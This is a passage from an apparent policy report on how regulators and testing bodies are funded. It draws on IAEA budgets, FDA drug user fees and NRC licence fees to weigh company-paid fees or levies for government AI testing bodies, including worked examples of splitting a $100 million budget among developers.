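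ElBaradei called the agreement a first step against "chronic under-funding", in the IAEA's announcement. Members did not take many more. Findlay's account of later budgets shows how far apart the secretariat and the board remained:

| Budget year | Increase requested | Increase agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | at least 4.6% | 2.8%, all for inflation |
| 2010 | 11% | 2.7%, plus 2.7% for inflation |
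| 2011 | 11% | 2%, plus 1% for inflation |
| 2012 | just over 5% | 1%, plus 1.1% for inflation |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5%, almost all above inflation |

The United States was sometimes the obstacle to a larger budget, but World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* describes the 2010 result as the outcome of an American-led push for more. Other governments, including Canada and Japan, were stricter, and the financial crisis had damaged their own budgets. The secretariat weakened its case by twice asking for an 11% increase in those years and often giving little evidence for its figures.

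### Whether flat funding did harm

The argument for zero real growth is that it made the agency set priorities. In 2012 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews organisations across the UN system, said the limit had stimulated efficiency and reform, and reported that members were broadly satisfied with the agency's work. Under ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, each department had to cut its spending by 5% and then bid for the money saved. From 2013 the agency also carried out dozens of staff proposals to simplify travel, meetings and paperwork. ElBaradei had evidently underestimated in 1998 how much waste remained.

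However, the same review found that the limit had "to some extent" prevented investment in buildings and technology. The agency spent about 0.6% of its budget on staff training, compared with around 1% at many other UN organisations. Its laboratories outside Vienna, which analyse inspectors' samples, had fallen behind current technology and didn't meet the agency's own safety and security recommendations. Some of the apparent savings were only postponed costs. In 2009 Pressenza reported that an expert commission had found the agency needed €80 million immediately to repair its infrastructure.

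American government laboratories disagreed about what the agency needed. A study covering 2010 to 2030 predicted that safeguards duties would quickly outgrow the money available. In 2012 another team agreed that zero real growth could not last, but thought that reforms might bring the budget back in line with needs. It would not recommend more money until the agency had finished those reforms. A 2008 commission of prominent experts had called for about €50 million more every year for several years, but it relied on the agency's own estimates.

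It is harder to show that flat funding affected detection. No publicly known case shows that inspectors missed a diversion because they lacked money, but a missed diversion might never become public. The failure in Iraq is weak evidence that the budget limit hurt detection, because inspectors then mostly lacked the legal power to look beyond the sites Iraq had declared. Money became a bigger constraint once they had wider powers. For example, taking environmental samples across large areas could help them find undeclared plants, but Findlay considers it far beyond the agency's means.

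Members could also cut the budget without reducing the inspectors' legal duties. While Iran was implementing the 2015 agreement, Amano told the board that a 1.3% cut that year particularly affected safeguards. He said demand for safeguards was growing much faster than the budget, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities*.

### Short of cash in 2025 and 2026

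An approved budget is of little use to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if members don't pay their shares. In November 2025, the EU told the agency's board that late payments had left it with a "serious liquidity situation" (EU, 2025). By June 2026, the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency was already looking for savings under a zero nominal growth budget.

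A few members owed most of the missing money. Carlson and Tilemann estimate that the United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, or roughly $250 million, and say that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. If every other member paid in full on 1 January and spending were even through the year, those payments would run out around 20 July.

The United States began paying its dues late to save one year's contribution in a single federal budget. Dues are payable in January, but in 1981 Congress, at the Reagan administration's request, moved the payment to the following American fiscal year, which starts in October. Catching up would mean paying twice in one year, which no later Congress has wanted to do.

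The more recent delays probably have additional causes, since the United States has also been withholding money from the wider UN. In August 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said he did not find this "illogical", given American dissatisfaction with the UN, but insisted that dues are an obligation. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* notes that he was then running for UN secretary-general, which gave him a reason to avoid offending Washington.

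The agency was still carrying out inspections in September, but Carlson and Tilemann describe the crisis as continuing. They point out that uncertainty is disruptive even when the money eventually arrives, because managers have to reschedule or cancel work. The only formal penalty for not paying is losing voting rights, which happens once a member is more than two years in arrears. A member can therefore pay many months late every year without penalty.

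The agency's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, covered only about two weeks of regular spending in 2014. It would have to cover at least six weeks to last from mid-August until October, when American money normally becomes available. The EU expected Grossi to propose changes to the fund as part of the 2027 budget.

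## Making the industry pay

Nuclear companies pay nothing directly towards international inspections, but those in the United States cover most of the cost of their national regulator. American drug companies also pay much of the cost of reviewing their products for approval. If AI developers paid similar user fees, a testing body would depend less on a department's spending limit or a yearly appropriation, but it might come to depend on the companies it examines.

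### Drug review fees

In the 1980s drug companies and patients' groups complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, took too long to approve new medicines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees and, in return, the FDA would hire more reviewers and decide most applications by fixed deadlines.

According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, a company pays one fee when it applies for approval of a drug and another every year for each eligible product already approved. Dividing the 2025 receipts by the number of fees paid gives about $4.3 million per full application and $404,000 per product. Small companies pay nothing for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are often exempt, so about 43% of applications brought in no fee that year.

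By law, the yearly product fees should raise 80% of the money, which keeps the total steady when the number of applications fluctuates. In 2024, application fees fell 25% short of their target, but product fees exceeded theirs by 6%, so the total missed its target by only 0.1%.

The fees paid for 77% of the FDA's drug review in 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. They rise automatically with inflation and can also rise with the number of applications. The British institute's 2025 settlement had no adjustment for either inflation or workload, and zero real growth let the nuclear inspectors' budget rise only with inflation. Extra money doesn't guarantee extra staff, though. By the end of 2025 the FDA's main drug centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts it had created to handle a larger workload.

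FDA review times fell after 1992. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. *FDA User Fees* (2023), by the health department's policy office (ASPE), credits the fees with helping to shorten reviews and get new treatments to patients sooner.

### Congress's share

Fees could have given Congress an excuse to stop funding the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2017) explains that the law tries to prevent this with "triggers", conditions the FDA must meet before it may collect and use the fees. One trigger protects the FDA's overall appropriation. Another requires the agency to spend at least as much taxpayer money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. For 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

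If the public contribution had fallen by 28%, it would have dropped below the minimum and the FDA would have lost the use of $1.36 billion in fees. Drug companies therefore have a reason to defend the FDA's public funding. But public spending can also fall by accident. After mass layoffs at the health department in April 2025, BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* reported a warning that the layoffs might push spending below the minimum, since spending from appropriations falls when the staff it pays for leave. The FDA met the minimum that year.

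Congress's minimum contribution rises with prices but not with the workload, so it hasn't stopped the industry's share from growing. Fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs in 2008 and 77% in 2025. Congress could have contributed only the minimum in 2025, which would have left companies to pay for 84% of the same work.

Congress also controls the fees through the yearly appropriations law, which must specify how much the FDA may collect. The FDA still holds $79 million from earlier years that it can't spend because the fees exceeded what Congress had appropriated. Later laws prevented this problem by appropriating any excess in advance.

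The arrangement expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over fees and performance targets, and Congress then writes the fees into law. The current version runs out on 30 September 2027. According to BIO (2026), the trade association for biotechnology companies, the FDA would lose its authority to collect fees if Congress missed that date. The threat of losing the fees has helped pass every renewal since 1997, but it also gives the companies a regular opportunity to ask for something in return.

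At the end of 2025 the FDA had enough fee money in reserve to keep reviewing drugs for about eleven and a half weeks if Congress failed to pass an appropriation. The American AI testing centre has no comparable income.

### Nuclear licence fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and other civilian uses of nuclear material, relies on industry even more. It must recover approximately all of its budget from fees, apart from activities the law excludes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).

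Licence holders and applicants pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for work on their own cases, mostly at an hourly rate. Annual fees then recover the rest, according to the commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the 2026 totals at $188.2 million for casework and $630.6 million for annual fees.

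| | FDA drug review, 2025 | NRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,759m | $971.5m |
| Paid by companies | $1,360m (77%) | $818.8m (84%) |
| Paid by taxpayers | $399m (23%) | $152.6m (16%) |
| Yearly charges as a share of fees | 80% (target) | 77% |
| Rule for public money | Minimum, rising with inflation | Covers excluded activities only |

In its proposed rule for the year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed slightly lower exclusions of $152.1 million. Half of this was for "fee-relief" activities, which Congress or the NRC thinks licence holders should not have to fund. Another $20.6 million was for work on nuclear exports and international cooperation. Developers of advanced reactors also pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, a subsidy that exists because Congress wants such reactors built.

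The NRC's income doesn't fall when companies submit fewer applications, because the annual fees rise to make up the difference. The remaining licence holders also pay more when a reactor closes. In 2026 the NRC proposed a cap on hourly charges for some licensing decisions, to encourage its staff to work faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objected that the cap would not make the NRC more efficient. The cap would probably also shift part of the cost of a long review to other companies.

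Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, but a larger budget costs taxpayers very little. That would be the system's most useful feature for a testing body inside a department with a tight budget.

### Do fees make regulators less independent?

The usual worry is that a regulator won't offend the companies that pay its staff. Researchers have mostly studied a narrower question, whether the deadlines that came with the FDA's drug fees led to worse decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing the deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff and would have been obvious at once. The harm from a hurried approval, however, might take years to appear.

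Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published an earlier study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

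The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. The share was only 28% in the study's data, so the two sides must have classified approvals very differently. One possible reason is that many applications go through several rounds of review, each with its own deadline.

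Carpenter published a correction that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed some too. The revised rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change them substantially. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been 11% and 7%, and the drugs approved near a deadline would have been about 1.6 times as likely to have a safety problem, instead of three times.

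The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

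The study also found the safety link again, this time in 337 drugs and after adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the first study, disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors and accounting for other possible explanations, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

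Difficult drugs might explain part of the pattern. Reviewers are likely to use all the time they have on a drug that raises safety questions, and such a drug is more likely to cause problems later even if nobody rushed. The safety result is therefore uncertain, but the change in timing is hard to explain without the deadlines.

None of this isolates the effect of who pays. A regulator funded only by taxpayers might have behaved the same way under the same deadlines. In an official survey in the early 2000s, 18% of the FDA's reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their doubts, but such pressure can come from patients and politicians as well as companies. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 study recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which the FDA could do without giving up its fees.

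Deadlines could cause problems for an AI testing body even if it charged no fees. The National Security Agency, for example, might face such problems under the time limits in Josh Gottheimer's bill.

### What AI companies have offered

So far, AI companies have mostly offered governments services instead of money. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed £100 million in computing and credits to Britain's biosecurity programme, while Anthropic committed up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Their combined contribution is usually described as up to £200 million in model credits, which leaves out the other kinds of help. In the United States, companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI science programme, according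 to FedScoop.

A laboratory can spend computing credits on analysing genetic sequences, but not on a biologist, a building or a freezer. Credits can free up cash if the laboratory had planned to pay for the same computing. Otherwise they let its existing staff do more, though it may not have enough of them to use the credits.

The stated value is also a poor guide to what the gift costs the donor. Suppose a company spends £40 on electricity and computing to provide model use that it sells for £100. If the laboratory uses only half of its credits before they expire, each £100 of credits costs the company £20. At that rate, £200 million of credits would cost the donors £40 million. The cost would be much higher if the companies had no spare computing capacity, because every credit used would then displace a sale.

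The value to the laboratory may be different again. If the laboratory would have spent £30 million of its own money on these models, a £200 million gift saves it only £30 million, although it may find good uses for the rest.

Credits can also make a public body dependent on a supplier. The body's staff may build software around one company's models and learn how those models tend to fail. When the credits run out, the body has to pay the normal price, persuade the company to renew them or rebuild its tools. The company might also withdraw the model or change its terms. The British laboratory has two donors, which reduces this risk if it can move its work between them.

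A laboratory that looks for dangerous pathogens doesn't judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, so the conflict of interest is limited. The conflict would be more serious for the AI Security Institute, whose staff might hesitate to criticise a company that supplied much of their computing. Free access to a model for testing is easier to justify, because testers can't examine a model without using it, and charging them would discourage thorough tests.

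Personal connections can raise similar questions. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026; the article prints euros where it means pounds) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, praising the government's "foresight" in opening the laboratory. His former role isn't evidence that he influenced the decision, but a government that accepts gifts from companies it tests should expect people to ask about such connections.

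### Proposals for a fee or levy

In 2024, an early version of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have created a state office for frontier models and let it charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the office before passing the bill, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

The testing fees proposed for the EU's AI Act covered only certain high-risk systems, but the EU already charges very large online platforms and search engines for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Each company's fee depends partly on its number of users and can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing. The same limit would be a poor choice for AI, because a developer can lose money for years while building some of the world's most capable models. Meta and TikTok challenged the fees, and an EU court ruled in their favour in September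 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from AI use. He wanted to share the gains from AI with people who lose their jobs, not to pay for testing. But at that rate, combined revenue of $3.3 billion would raise about $100 million, the yearly sum that Jay Obernolte proposed for the American centre and then withdrew.

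### Dividing $100 million between five developers

If five developers shared a testing budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each developer's fee would be

fee = $100 million × (its revenue / combined revenue)

The table uses invented revenues that add up to $100 billion.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as a share of revenue | Proportional fee |
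|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | $20m | 0.05% | $40m |
| B | $30bn | $20m | 0.07% | $30m |
| C | $20bn | $20m | 0.10% | $20m |
| D | $8bn | $20m | 0.25% | $8m |
| E | $2bn | $20m | 1.00% | $2m |

With equal fees, the smallest developer pays 20 times the share of its revenue that the largest pays. With proportional fees, every company pays 0.1% of its revenue, but developer A supplies 40% of the testing body's income. If A moved abroad or went bankrupt, the other four would each have to pay 0.17% to keep the budget at $100 million.

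The definition of revenue can greatly change each company's fee. Suppose B belongs to a company that earns $400 billion from advertising and its other businesses. If the law counted all of that, B's fee would rise from $30 million to $85 million and A's would fall to less than $9 million. If the law counted only revenue from AI, B could reduce its fee by including its models in other products for free. Revenue is also a poor guide to the cost of testing, since a small company's model may need as much testing as a large one's.

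A mixed system could deal with some of these problems. The law could copy the split used for drug fees, raising 20% of the money from charges for each new model and 80% from yearly fees based on revenue.

### Whether AI testing should have a fee

Supporters of a fee can argue that developers should pay to have their models checked because they create the risk and earn the revenue. If developers then raise their prices, customers around the world will bear the cost. This would partly solve the problem of British or American taxpayers funding testing that makes people in every country safer.

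A fee would also ease fiscal pressure. If companies funded testing, its budget would not have to shrink when a finance minister needed money for defence, and the people running other science programmes would have less reason to resent its growth. The amounts are small for the largest developers, which spend much more on building models.

A company can't sell a new drug without approval or run a nuclear reactor without a licence, so it has little choice about paying the regulator's fees. In Britain and the United States, however, AI developers let government testers in voluntarily. If testers charged for each examination, only developers who cooperated would pay. A workable fee would have to apply to every developer above a certain size, whether or not testers had examined its models. That requires a law, and in the United States Congress would also have to let the testing body keep the money,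 which would normally go to the Treasury.

Five companies are also a much narrower base than the drug industry, which paid fees on about 2,800 products in 2025. With so few payers, each would have more influence when the fees came up for renewal. They might ask for quicker tests or a promise to keep results confidential. Companies outside the country's jurisdiction, including foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download, would pay nothing, even though their models also need testing.

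Some of these risks depend on how the law sets the fee. The law could fix the formula for longer than five years and have the tax authority collect the money, so that testers never had to negotiate with the companies. Payment would not depend on a test's result or speed. Congress or Parliament could also fix the public share of the budget, to prevent the gradual shift towards industry money that happened at the FDA. If taxpayers paid a quarter of a $100 million budget, their $25 million would be slightly less than the $27 million the Trump administration has already requested for the American centre. Five developers splitting the rest equally would pay $15 million each.
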